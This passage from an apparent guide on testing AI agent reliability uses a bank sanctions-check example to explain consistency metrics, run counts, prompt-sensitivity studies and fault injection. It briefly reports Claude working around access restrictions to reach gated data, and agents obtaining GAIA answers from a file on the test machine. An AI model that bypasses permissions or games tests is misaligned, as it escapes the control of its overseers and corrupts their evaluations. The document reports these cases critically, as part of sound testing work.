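The measure is coarse when there are few runs. With five runs, a single failure cuts a task's score from 1 to 0.36. An agent that has a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.20 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs did not all have the same outcome, until four readers noticed the error.

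### Comparing the paths

Two runs can reach the same decision by different routes. Tool-sequence similarity measures how closely the routes match. It starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of tools into the other. Take a complete run of the customer check and the faulty one from the Ostrel case:

```
Run A: get_registration, get_owners, search_sanctions,
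       search_sanctions, search_sanctions, record_decision
Run B: get_registration, get_owners, search_sanctions, record_decision
```

Deleting two searches from run A produces run B, so the distance is 2. Dividing that distance by the length of the longer run and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. With more than two runs, the tester averages the similarity over all pairs.

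Rabanser and colleagues use this measure for the order of actions and a different one for the mix of actions, which compares only how often each tool appears. (It is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two sets of proportions.) Here is how three other runs compare with run A on both, taking logarithms to base 2:

| Other run | Order | Mix |
|---|---|---|
| Searches one name instead of three | 0.67 | 0.95 |
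| Looks up the owners before the registration | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Makes three searches, all for Ana Moss | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neither column would help the bank much on its own. A harmless change of order gets the same order score as leaving out two required checks. The run that searches three times for the same person gets a perfect score on both, because neither measure covers the arguments.

Yagubyan adds a measure for that, called argument consistency, which compares the calls at the same position in two runs. The score is the number of argument values the calls share divided by the number of distinct values across both. If two runs send an email to the same address with the same subject but different text, they share two of four distinct values, so the score is 0.5. This would catch the repeated searches for Ana Moss, but it would penalise "Moss, Ana" just as heavily, even if the search tool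 treats both spellings alike.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the agent has passed every run so far. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n     (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

So n runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For small n, the approximation is a little pessimistic, and the exact figures are these:

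| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Published tests often use five runs, but an agent that fails almost half the time could still pass all five. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

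A single failure in n runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. With several failures, the true rate could be well above or below the observed one. For example, eight successes in ten runs are consistent with any true success rate from about 44% to 97%. Comparing two failure rates, such as those before and after a repair, takes even more runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test cases resemble the cases the agent will meet. Three hundred clean runs on Ostrel Tools are good evidence about that customer but very little evidence about others. Clean runs on 300 different customers, checked once each, put an upper limit on the average failure rate, but they can miss a type of customer the agent always gets wrong. If one customer in 1,000 is a trust, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no trusts. The bank therefore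 needs to test many ordinary customers and to run each of a hand-picked set of unusual ones repeatedly. Strictly, it must also restart the count whenever the provider changes the model.

### Same tools, different arguments

Yagubyan used most of these measures on office work. The 19 tasks included emailing a contact about a changed meeting, finding a free hour in a calendar and adding up the value of an electronics inventory. Six models did each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, the usual default, producing 1,140 traces. The models came out between May 2024 and May 2025, so they are now old. The newest is Claude Sonnet 4.

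Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87, and argument consistency averaged 0.69. The models mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied in the arguments they passed. Part of the gap between the two scores arises because argument consistency counts a step as zero if the two runs called different tools there. The agents' closing messages to the user matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so an automatic test should check the tool calls and not the text.

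Vague tasks produced more variation. On four deliberately underspecified requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the other tasks, and tool-sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89. This is consistent with the planning gap causing much of the variation, though four tasks are very few. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying a task improves consistency more than changing the model does. The evidence for this is stronger for arguments, where the differences between models could have been chance, than for the choice of tools, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71 and the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

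When two runs diverged, 60% of the first differences came in the first two steps. This is weak evidence that agents tend to diverge early, because the tasks were short. Even the hard ones took three calls on average, and if differences were spread evenly over three steps, two-thirds of them would fall in the first two. Yagubyan uses the figure to suggest a lightweight monitor that compares only the first two tool calls of each run with a reference. This monitor would have missed the Ostrel fault, which began at the third call.

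The study's most useful claim is that agents tend to be correct more often when they use similar sequences of tools each time they run a task. Yagubyan scored every trace for correctness and grouped the combinations of model and task by tool-sequence similarity. The most consistent group was correct 90.2% of the time and the least consistent 61.2%. (The text describes these groups as halves, but the graph shows thirds, with the middle one at 77%.) If this holds more widely, a tester could spot tasks on which an agent is unreliable, without knowing the right answers, by running each task several times and comparing the runs.

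The scoring may explain part of the link between similarity and correctness. It required each run to use certain tools, so a run that left one out lost marks for correctness and usually lowered the similarity as well. Harder tasks may also make agents both less consistent and less accurate. And because the comparison is between groups of runs, it doesn't show that the run that differs from the rest of its group is the one that failed. An agent that made the same mistake in every run, such as skipping the search on Pendrick Holdings, would still have perfect similarity.

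Argument consistency, by contrast, had no clear relation to correctness (the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance), and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. That is believable for a contact search that treats "Alice" and "alice" alike. But the customer check depends on which names the agent passes to the sanctions search, so a bank can't assume that differences in them are harmless.

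### The Princeton study

In a broader study, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two existing sets of tasks. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with a simulated customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight. The test compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and calculating.

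Each agent did every task five times. The temperature was zero where the researchers could set it, so for those models the variation came from sources other than sampling. Six of the 15 are reasoning models and ran at their default settings. The researchers then calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the mix and order of actions, and in cost and time |
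| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, with changed data formats and with reworded requests, each divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, such as verifying the customer's identity, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

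Their main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over about two years while reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The dashboard's pages for individual models and companies show what this looks like. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover two OpenAI models released four months apart, and Princeton's *Provider* page for Google covers an older and a newer Gemini model:

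| Model and tasks | Accuracy | Outcome | Mix | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

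In each pair, the newer model's outcomes were more consistent. But on GAIA, Gemini's accuracy rose by 24 points while its runs became less alike in the mix and order of actions. Consistency also varies with the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5's combined consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

With five runs per task, an outcome consistency of 0.83 still implies that the runs disagreed on between 18% and 27% of the tasks. Combined with GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%, this puts its pass^5 at roughly 58% to 74%. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, by Toloka, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, reports a lower pass^5 of 52% for GPT-5.5 on Toloka's own set of office tasks. That was the highest of the 18 models tested.

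Rabanser and colleagues also found that the mix of actions was consistently more stable than the order of actions. They call this pattern "what but not when" and take it as a sign of weak planning. But the two measures have different scales, so some of the gap would appear even if the agents never reordered anything. In the example above, dropping two of the three searches gave scores of 0.95 for mix and 0.67 for order, although the remaining actions stayed in the same order.

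The finding that reliability has barely improved also depends on how the study defines reliability. An agent that always fails scores as high on outcome consistency as one that always succeeds. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the dashboard, with an average accuracy of 16.7%, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, and one with an accuracy of 79.1% had 0.81. Most users would consider the second agent much better, and pass^k would show the difference. The researchers designed the measure to separate reliability from accuracy, so agents can succeed much more dependably even when their measured reliability barely improves.

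The temperature setting may also make the trend look weaker than it is. Five of the ten models released since the start of 2025 ran with sampling switched on, compared with one of the five older models. This makes the newer models look less consistent than they would under equal conditions, though nobody has measured by how much.

To measure robustness to faults, the researchers disrupted 20% of calls with faults such as timeouts and server errors. Most models did almost as well as without faults, and the researchers concluded that the models handle technical failures gracefully. But the test was gentler than the 20% figure suggests, because in the published pseudocode the test software tries up to three times to recover a disrupted call before the agent sees an error. The three attempts have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all of them fail in 10.5% of cases, and only about 2% of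 all calls would have returned a fault to the agent.

Rewording the requests caused more trouble. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on τ-bench, but Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal accuracy on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline tools in τ-bench leave few ways to act on a misreading, while on the open web a small misunderstanding can lead to a completely different search. The score compares averages, so an agent would also appear perfectly robust if rewording broke ten tasks and fixed ten others.

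The agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Recent models, especially Claude, have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but have improved less at identifying which runs failed. On τ-bench, most agents' ratings were no better than chance at separating failed runs from successful ones, so a bank could not rely on low confidence to select cases for human review. Rule violations became much rarer in the newest models, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. However, another language model judged the violations, and its mistakes could affect these results.

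In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it has no results for models released since May. The team repaired the GAIA test for the final version of the study after finding that agents could get the answers from a file on the test machine or from websites that host copies of the questions.

### Is consistency worth measuring?

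Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections. One is that separate measures of reliability are redundant, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that is always right is also consistent, and it can be completely confident without being wrong. They accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect. Of two equally accurate agents, like A and B above, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can identify, while the other may fail on a different set each time.

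The reply is sound at today's accuracy, but the objection gets stronger as agents improve. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. This minimum applies only to outcomes, so a bank can't tell from high accuracy whether the agent carried out the same checks each time.

Others may object that varied behaviour is sometimes good. Someone brainstorming with an agent wants different ideas on each run, and an agent that tries several routes may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say users can leave out or reweight measures that don't suit their purpose.

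That is reasonable, but it leaves the user with the hard part, deciding which differences matter, since some variation is welcome even in a strict process. If the bank's agent looks up who owns Pendrick Holdings on three runs out of ten, it gets a lower similarity score than an agent that never does, although the extra look-up is an improvement. The bank therefore has to decide which differences it would mind before it measures consistency. It would certainly mind a change in the list of names, but probably not a change in the order of the searches.

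## Testing whether rewording the request changes the run

Different managers will ask for the same customer check in different words. If the agent searches for Pendrick Holdings in response to one manager's wording but not another's, the bank's checks depend on which manager wrote the request. To test for this, the bank has to use wordings that ask for the same thing, and check whether switching between them changes the result more often than repeating one of them does.

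### Three kinds of change

"Prompt sensitivity" can refer to three different things, which need different remedies:

| Change | Example from the bank | If the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Find its entry in the company register" instead of "Look up its registration" | The agent is at fault |
| Layout | The same sentences as a bulleted list | The agent is at fault |
| Choice between readings | "No person or company involved" instead of "nobody involved" | The original instruction left the choice open |

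Paraphrasing the request or changing its layout doesn't change what the bank asked for, so it shouldn't change what the agent does. But "nobody involved" could reasonably mean no person, or no person or company, and an agent that switches between these readings across runs hasn't misunderstood the manager. The remedy is to rewrite the instruction or let the agent ask which reading is meant. A test shouldn't count "no person or company involved" as a paraphrase, because that would treat the manager's vagueness as the agent's error.

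It can be hard to tell whether a rewording still makes the same request. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) counted "is the book in the sidetable yet?" as a paraphrase of "put a book in sidetable" in their study of household instructions, *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. Someone who heard the question might answer "no" without moving the book.

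### How to run the test

A tester can collect wordings from the people who will write the requests or have a model generate them, but someone has to check that they all ask for the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had one model reword test questions and other models discard versions that changed the meaning. People agreed with the verdicts on 97–98% of the pairs they checked. Kim and colleagues had three people judge 328 rewordings and concluded that 97.3% kept the meaning. All the failures came from swapped words, such as "wipe" for a cloth or "tine" for a fork. At a bank, changing "refer it to compliance" to "report it to compliance" can change the request, because reporting a customer can mean recording a suspicion of money laundering, so a compliance officer should read every variant.

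The tester then runs each wording several times on the same case. Suppose the original succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and a paraphrase in 5 of 10. If the wording makes no difference, the 13 successes are spread over the 20 runs at random, and Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven:

```
P(8 and 5)  = C(10, 8)  × C(10, 5) / C(20, 13) = 0.146
P(9 and 4)  = C(10, 9)  × C(10, 4) / C(20, 13) = 0.027
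P(10 and 3) = C(10, 10) × C(10, 3) / C(20, 13) = 0.002

sum  = 0.175
Counting splits in either direction: p = 2 × 0.175 = 0.35
```

Chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in three, so the result shows nothing yet. The same success rates in more runs would be stronger evidence:

| Runs of each wording | Successes | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 and 5 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 16 and 10 | 0.10 |
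| 40 | 32 and 20 | 0.01 |

When a tester tries several wordings and reports the best and the worst, chance differences are even easier to mistake for an effect of wording. If five wordings each have a true success rate of 80% and get ten runs, the best will beat the worst by nearly three successes on average. To allow for this, a tester can shuffle the wording labels among the runs many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a spread at least as large as the real one.

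The runs should also alternate between wordings, because the model or its server may change during the test. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave agents open-ended instructions and later repeated one set of runs with the same wording. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a file or set itself a task in 8 of 15 runs the first time and in all 15 the second time. If this model were tested alone, p would be about 0.006, although its increase was the largest among ten models. If the second set had used a new wording, the increase would have looked like a clear effect of the rewording.

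With many cases, it is convenient to count how often two runs disagree. If a case succeeds with probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under another, then

```
within one wording    = average of 2p₁(1 − p₁) and 2p₂(1 − p₂)
between two wordings  = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)
between − within      = (p₁ − p₂)²
```

If one wording succeeds in 80% of runs and another in 50%, two runs disagree on average 41% of the time when they share a wording and 50% of the time when they don't. That nine-point difference is much smaller than the 30-point difference in success rates.

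Faghih and colleagues made this comparison with four models on three sets of questions, using seven wordings of each question and five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than answers to the same wording. In the twelfth, the model got almost everything wrong. On one set, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. By the formula, that corresponds to a typical gap of about 33 percentage points between the success rates of two wordings of one question.

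This means that pass^k, measured on one wording, overstates how dependable a model is for people who phrase things differently. The chance that all five attempts would succeed was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when each attempt used a different wording than when all five used the same one. Varying the wording also raised the chance of at least one success, so rephrasing a failed request may help someone who can check the answer.

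The comparison used questions with short answers, but Faghih and colleagues also tested single tool calls. For the median model, the outcome depended on the wording in 20% to 24% of those tasks. They ran each wording only once, so a little of this is probably chance.

If each customer gets three runs with each wording, the bank can count the customers the agent handles correctly every time. McNemar's test compares b, the number that become reliable under the new wording, with c, the number that stop being reliable:

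```
χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)
```

Chance produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. With 12 gains and 4 losses, the value is 4.0, just above that threshold. With 40 gains and 32 losses, the net gain is still eight customers, but the value is only 0.9. The bank can apply the same test to a particular step, for example by counting the customers for whom the agent searched every company name.

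### Words against layout

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, compared changes in wording with changes in presentation. They took questions in arithmetic, competition mathematics and fact-finding across several documents, and altered them in five ways. Two changed the wording, by paraphrasing the whole question or by replacing a few verbs and adjectives with synonyms. The other three changed the presentation, by reordering the sentences, reformatting them or adding an irrelevant one. The study covers 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, with 1,530 runs on original questions and about 11,150 on altered ones.

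The researchers counted how often the final answer differed from the agent's answer to the original question, whether or not either was right. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer more often than presentation changes did, by 19.7 percentage points on average, and the difference went the same way in 64 of the 68 combinations. The researchers matched the two groups for the amount of text altered, so the gap isn't just due to paraphrases changing more characters.

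Zhang and Guo report no reruns of the unchanged questions, so their rates include run-to-run variation. That variation should affect both groups alike and so should not change the gap. The quality of the paraphrases is a bigger worry. A very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote them and a slightly larger one checked them, whereas simple code made the presentation changes. Any paraphrase that altered the question but passed the check would widen the gap. Leaving out the Qwen models that answered the questions reduces the gap to 11.1 points, which implies a gap of roughly 40 points for those models.

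To see how the effect develops during a run, the researchers examined 1,800 runs of another model, Qwen2.5-14B. Paraphrases and synonyms left the first action unchanged, but from the second step the agent's written reasoning was less similar to the original than it was after layout changes, by 5.6 points at step 2 and about 9 points at steps 3 and 4. On this model, the gap in final answers between the two kinds of change was only about one point, even on the tasks where the researchers expected it to be largest.

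Seven of the ten models in the main comparison have nine billion parameters or fewer, and every task ends in an answer rather than an action such as opening an account. *AgentDiff* is therefore less useful for estimating how often a current agent would treat a customer differently because of how a request was worded than for showing that words matter more than layout.

### When the agent has to act on a synonym

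Kim and colleagues tested agents that have to act, in a text game about household tasks. They reworded 226 instructions in 29 ways, varying the objects and the actions separately. Success rates fell by between 21% and 52% of their original level, depending on the model. Most of the damage came from synonyms for objects:

| Agent | "Book" | "Hardcover book" | "Novel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B, trained on this game | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
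| Qwen3-14B, not trained on it | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, not trained on it | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% |

The agent was trained on instructions built from a few fixed templates. It beat much larger models when instructions used the templates' wording, but did worse than them when synonyms replaced those words.

The agents could mostly interpret the synonyms: given the full list of objects in the game, the 7-billion-parameter models matched nearly 80% of them correctly. During a task, though, an agent sees only the objects it has come across. If the request is for a novel and the agent finds a book, an unopened drawer might still contain an object labelled "novel". Some delay is therefore reasonable, but the agents often never took the book. The researchers wrote a small program that estimates whether a better match is still likely to turn up and, if not, replaces the noun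 in the instruction with the label the agent has seen. This raised GiGPO-7B's overall success on the reworded tasks from 61.8% to 77.4%.

The bank could have the same problem if its paragraph said "shareholders" and the register returned a list of "members", the legal term in Britain for the same people. Using the tool's words in the instruction would remove that source of error, but the managers would still tend to use other words.

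Questions and hints were the next most harmful rewordings in the household tasks. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, also found that indirect requests were the most consistently harmful. The agents failed mainly by leaving out required actions, which produces no error message, as in the Ostrel case.

Rewording can also make an agent less likely to refuse. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested small models that turn operators' requests into formal service targets and should reject invalid ones. Rephrasing lowered the rejection rate in 15 of 16 configurations, by up to 18.8 points. With a similar effect, the bank's agent would approve companies it should have referred, so a paraphrase test needs cases where the right decision is a referral.

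### Instructions with no single reading

Kozachek and Srivastava studied the opposite extreme, instructions so open that almost any behaviour fits them. They gave ten models folders of invented records from a city budget, a hospital, a college and a water-monitoring programme. Agents wrote a file or set themselves a task in 18.7% of runs when told "Do what you want" or something similar, and in 86.0% when asked for a short summary of the files. The rate was only 19% for "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", an instruction a busy manager might write.

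In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but the harness gave it no way to ask for one. These runs counted as inaction, although asking would have been a sensible response.

Two models also received reworded versions of the open instructions, with ten runs for each combination of wording and folder. The kind of result stayed much the same across wordings. Llama-3.1-8B wrote only generic filler, and Qwen2.5-7B rarely wrote anything, though it based what it did write on the records. But the rates varied a great deal. With the college's records, Qwen said it needed an instruction in none of the ten runs under one rewording of "Do what you want" and in all ten under another. The two rewordings were "Do whatever you would like to do" and "It is entirely up to you what you do".

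The vagueness of an instruction explains why runs of the same wording differ, but not why two equally vague wordings give such different rates. The paraphrase test therefore still works on a vague instruction, as long as all the variants leave the same things unspecified.

### What clearer instructions change

If ambiguity causes failures, making the instruction more precise should reduce them. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested ambiguity alongside two other possible causes, chance and the agent's choice of strategy. Their agents operated a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and scripts checked whether each task succeeded. Their main measure, pass^3, was the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

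The researchers first removed randomness from the model by setting the temperature to zero and using software that gives the same output whatever the batch size. In another condition, they also had the model write one plan from the instruction and the opening screen, then reused that plan in every run.

| Model | Normal sampling | Deterministic | Deterministic, reused plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |
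| OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |

Deterministic output helped two models, including UI-TARS, but harmed Qwen. Reusing a plan undid the harm to Qwen but lost most of UI-TARS's gain. Removing chance makes an agent repeat its failures as well as its successes, and a plan written in advance may be a bad one. Even with deterministic output, the runs weren't identical. Qwen's average success rate was 0.293, well above its pass^3 of 0.166, presumably because the desktop behaved slightly differently each time.

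In a further test, the researchers changed the look of the desktop instead of the layout of the prompt, making cosmetic changes in two of the three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557, a statistically significant drop by McNemar's test. GPT-5's fell from 0.454 to 0.416, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

To test the effect of ambiguity, the researchers rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria explicitly. They also let the agent retry a failed run up to five times, telling it either only that the run had failed or what was wrong.

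| Model | Original | Clarified | Retries, told only of the failure | Retries, told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.576 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.496 | 0.634 |

With clarification, GPT-5 handled a net 48 more tasks reliably, and Claude handled 22 more. Kimi's gain of nine could be due to chance, though its total number of successful runs rose significantly.

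The clarified instructions drew on the scripts that decided whether a task had succeeded. The researchers avoided details that would make a task trivial, but they still knew what the scripts checked, which an ordinary user wouldn't. The results therefore combine the effect of removing an ambiguity with the effect of including information about how success is judged. Having someone who hasn't seen the scripts write the clarifications could separate the two effects. The messages about what was wrong have the same problem, because the simulated user who wrote them had access to the evaluation results.

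Clearer instructions also mainly helped the agents meet the checker's requirements more often, and did less to make their results consistent. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 0.576 to 0.681, almost as much as its pass^3. The gap between the two measures, which reflects tasks that succeed only sometimes, shrank from 0.122 to 0.105 for GPT-5 and from 0.090 to 0.058 for Claude, but grew from 0.151 to 0.173 for Kimi.

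Finally, the researchers extracted a plan from earlier runs of each clarified task, using the true outcomes to tell good runs from bad, and gave the agent that plan for its next runs. After two rounds, pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.651 for GPT-5 and from 0.382 to 0.424 for Kimi, but fell from 0.673 to 0.662 for Claude. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that Claude's tendency to solve tasks by writing code hid some of its actions from the software that compared the runs.

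### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Some researchers think that models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes largely from how tests mark answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. Many tests mark answers by rigid rules, such as looking for a particular format or comparing the probabilities of the option letters. A new template can lead a model to give the right answer in a form that the rule doesn't recognise. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rule-based marking ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation was half a point.

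The objection is sound for average scores, but the researchers' own human check shows that an average can hide changes in individual answers. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. Hua and colleagues read this as minimal variation, yet for the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the template. Gains and losses cancel out in the average, but a bank can't offset a wrongly approved customer against a wrongly referred one.

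How much the objection applies to agents depends on what the test measures. *AgentDiff* is vulnerable because it compares final answers. When a second model re-judged a sample of the decisions, the gap between wording and layout was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations. The household study is much less vulnerable, since the game's state determines success and no one has to interpret the agent's words. The desktop tasks fall in between, because their scripts inspect the computer but can still reject a reasonable result if they require a more specific one.

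Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, come closest to a direct test. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions about molecules, under five wordings, with tools that return the exact answer. When Qwen3-8B had to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, it called the tool and answered correctly under four wordings, but under the fifth it tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of tokens and got the question wrong.

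The researchers measured how much the accuracy gap between two models changed across wordings. The median change was 2 percentage points when the prompt already contained the tool's result, and 17 points when the models had to decide whether to call the tool. The marking and the tool's answers were the same in both conditions, so a marking artefact can't explain why the second figure was larger. The wording affected whether the models called the tool. On questions about networks of connected points, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every run under one wording and in fewer than a third under another.

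The same study also supports Hua and colleagues. For the network questions without tools, the median difference between wordings fell from 25 points to 5 when the only change was where the software read the model's answer. A benchmark can contain both scoring artefacts and real changes in behaviour, and a tester can tell them apart by checking the tool calls.

Part of the effect on tool calls came from an instruction to give the answer alone, which a model could take as a reason not to call a tool. Removing that instruction nearly eliminated the variation in Llama's tool use on the network questions, but left most of the variation in two other models on the molecule tasks. The harness's format for tool calls also mattered. When three of the models used their built-in format instead of plain text, they called a tool in every molecule run, whatever the wording. But on questions about financial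 tables, Mistral-Small-24B used tools in 28% to 90% of runs, depending on the wording, even with its built-in format.

Rewording does not always change the outcome. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) used a fixed threshold to decide whether small models were good enough for particular jobs in a harness. It repeated the test with three neutral paraphrases, and none overturned the verdict, although 3 of the 112 results touched or crossed the threshold.

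Recent large models can be very stable on a simple instruction. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) tested five wordings of one rule for choosing which stored record to check, with and without an added record identifier, and ran each version 40 times. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the intended record in all 400 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed at most once in each set of 40. The rewordings changed only small things, such as a verb form or the position of an adverb, but two of them each failed with one of the five models tested.

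## Testing what the agent does when a step fails

The tools mostly worked in the tests described so far, but in live use a sanctions search will sometimes time out, and the bank needs to know what its agent does next.

The program has a branch that refers the customer to compliance after three failed attempts. The same branch handles failures of the register and the list of owners, so a tester can confirm the behaviour by disconnecting each tool once. For an agent, a timeout is just another result in the prompt, and the model has to choose a response. The manager's instruction is to refer a company unless "everything is in order". That arguably covers a check that never ran, but the agent has to infer that itself.

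### Possible responses to a timeout

The agent could do at least six things:

| Response | Acceptable at the bank? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the search | Yes, up to a limit | The developers |
| Use another source | Only if compliance has approved it | Compliance |
| Ask a person | Yes, if someone is there to answer | The manager |
| Stop and refer the customer | Yes | Compliance |
| Decide without the search | No | Compliance |
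| Get around a restriction | No | Whoever set the restriction |

Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating a call to `record_decision` could record the decision twice if the first call worked and only the reply was lost. Using another source can make things worse by hiding the fault. An agent that can't reach the current sanctions list might search the outdated one, get "no matches" and carry on. Asking works only if the harness gives the agent a way to ask. Deciding without the search is especially dangerous if the agent still records "no matches" as its reason.

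The last row applies when the search fails because the agent lacks permission. Agents sometimes get around such limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude worked around restrictions, for example to reach data that required an access token or a fee. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, but Claude's improvised solutions went further than anyone had intended.

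The bank has to fill in a table like this before testing, because otherwise the tester can't mark a run as right or wrong. The bank could also put the answers in the agent's instructions, which would close this part of the planning gap.

### Failures without an error message

A timeout is easy to notice because it produces an error message. Suppose instead that the search tool still reads the old Consolidated List, and that one of the owners came under sanctions after updates to it stopped. The search returns "no matches", just as a working search would for an owner who was not under sanctions. The prompt is identical in both situations, so even a perfect model could not tell them apart from that result. It would need a further check, such as searching for a name added to the current list last week. The tool's developers could also make the fault visible by returning the date of the data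 with every result.

The program would have the same problem, and Starling's faulty screening ran for more than five years. But some faults that produce no error message leave a clue in the text. If the register returned an owner with 140% of the shares, a careful agent could notice the mistake, while the program would search for that owner's name and continue.

A wrong tool description can also do damage without causing an error. If `search_sanctions` is wrongly described as covering only people, the agent has a good reason not to search for Pendrick Holdings, and skipping the search doesn't trigger an error.

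A step can also finish without an error and still make later steps wrong. If the agent copies the company number as C-1024 instead of C-1042, it gets a real company, its owners and clean searches, all for the wrong customer. The program can't make this copying mistake because it passes the number unchanged from one line to the next in a variable.

### Injecting faults

Waiting for tools to break is a slow way to test, so testers use fault injection, which means making the tools fail on purpose. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, does this with a wrapper around every tool call. In outline:

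```python
def call_tool(tool, args):
    if random() < 0.20:
        fault = choose_fault()
        if fault.has_message:
            return fault.message         # the tool never runs
        return fault.alter(tool(args))   # the tool runs, but its result changes
    return tool(args)
```

The faults include timeouts, rate limits (requests refused because there were too many), truncated replies, changed data formats and stale data. After the run, software checks the final state, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking on the right flight.

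A small chance of a fault on each call affects most runs. With a 20% chance and eight calls:

```
P(no fault)            = 0.80⁸    = 0.17
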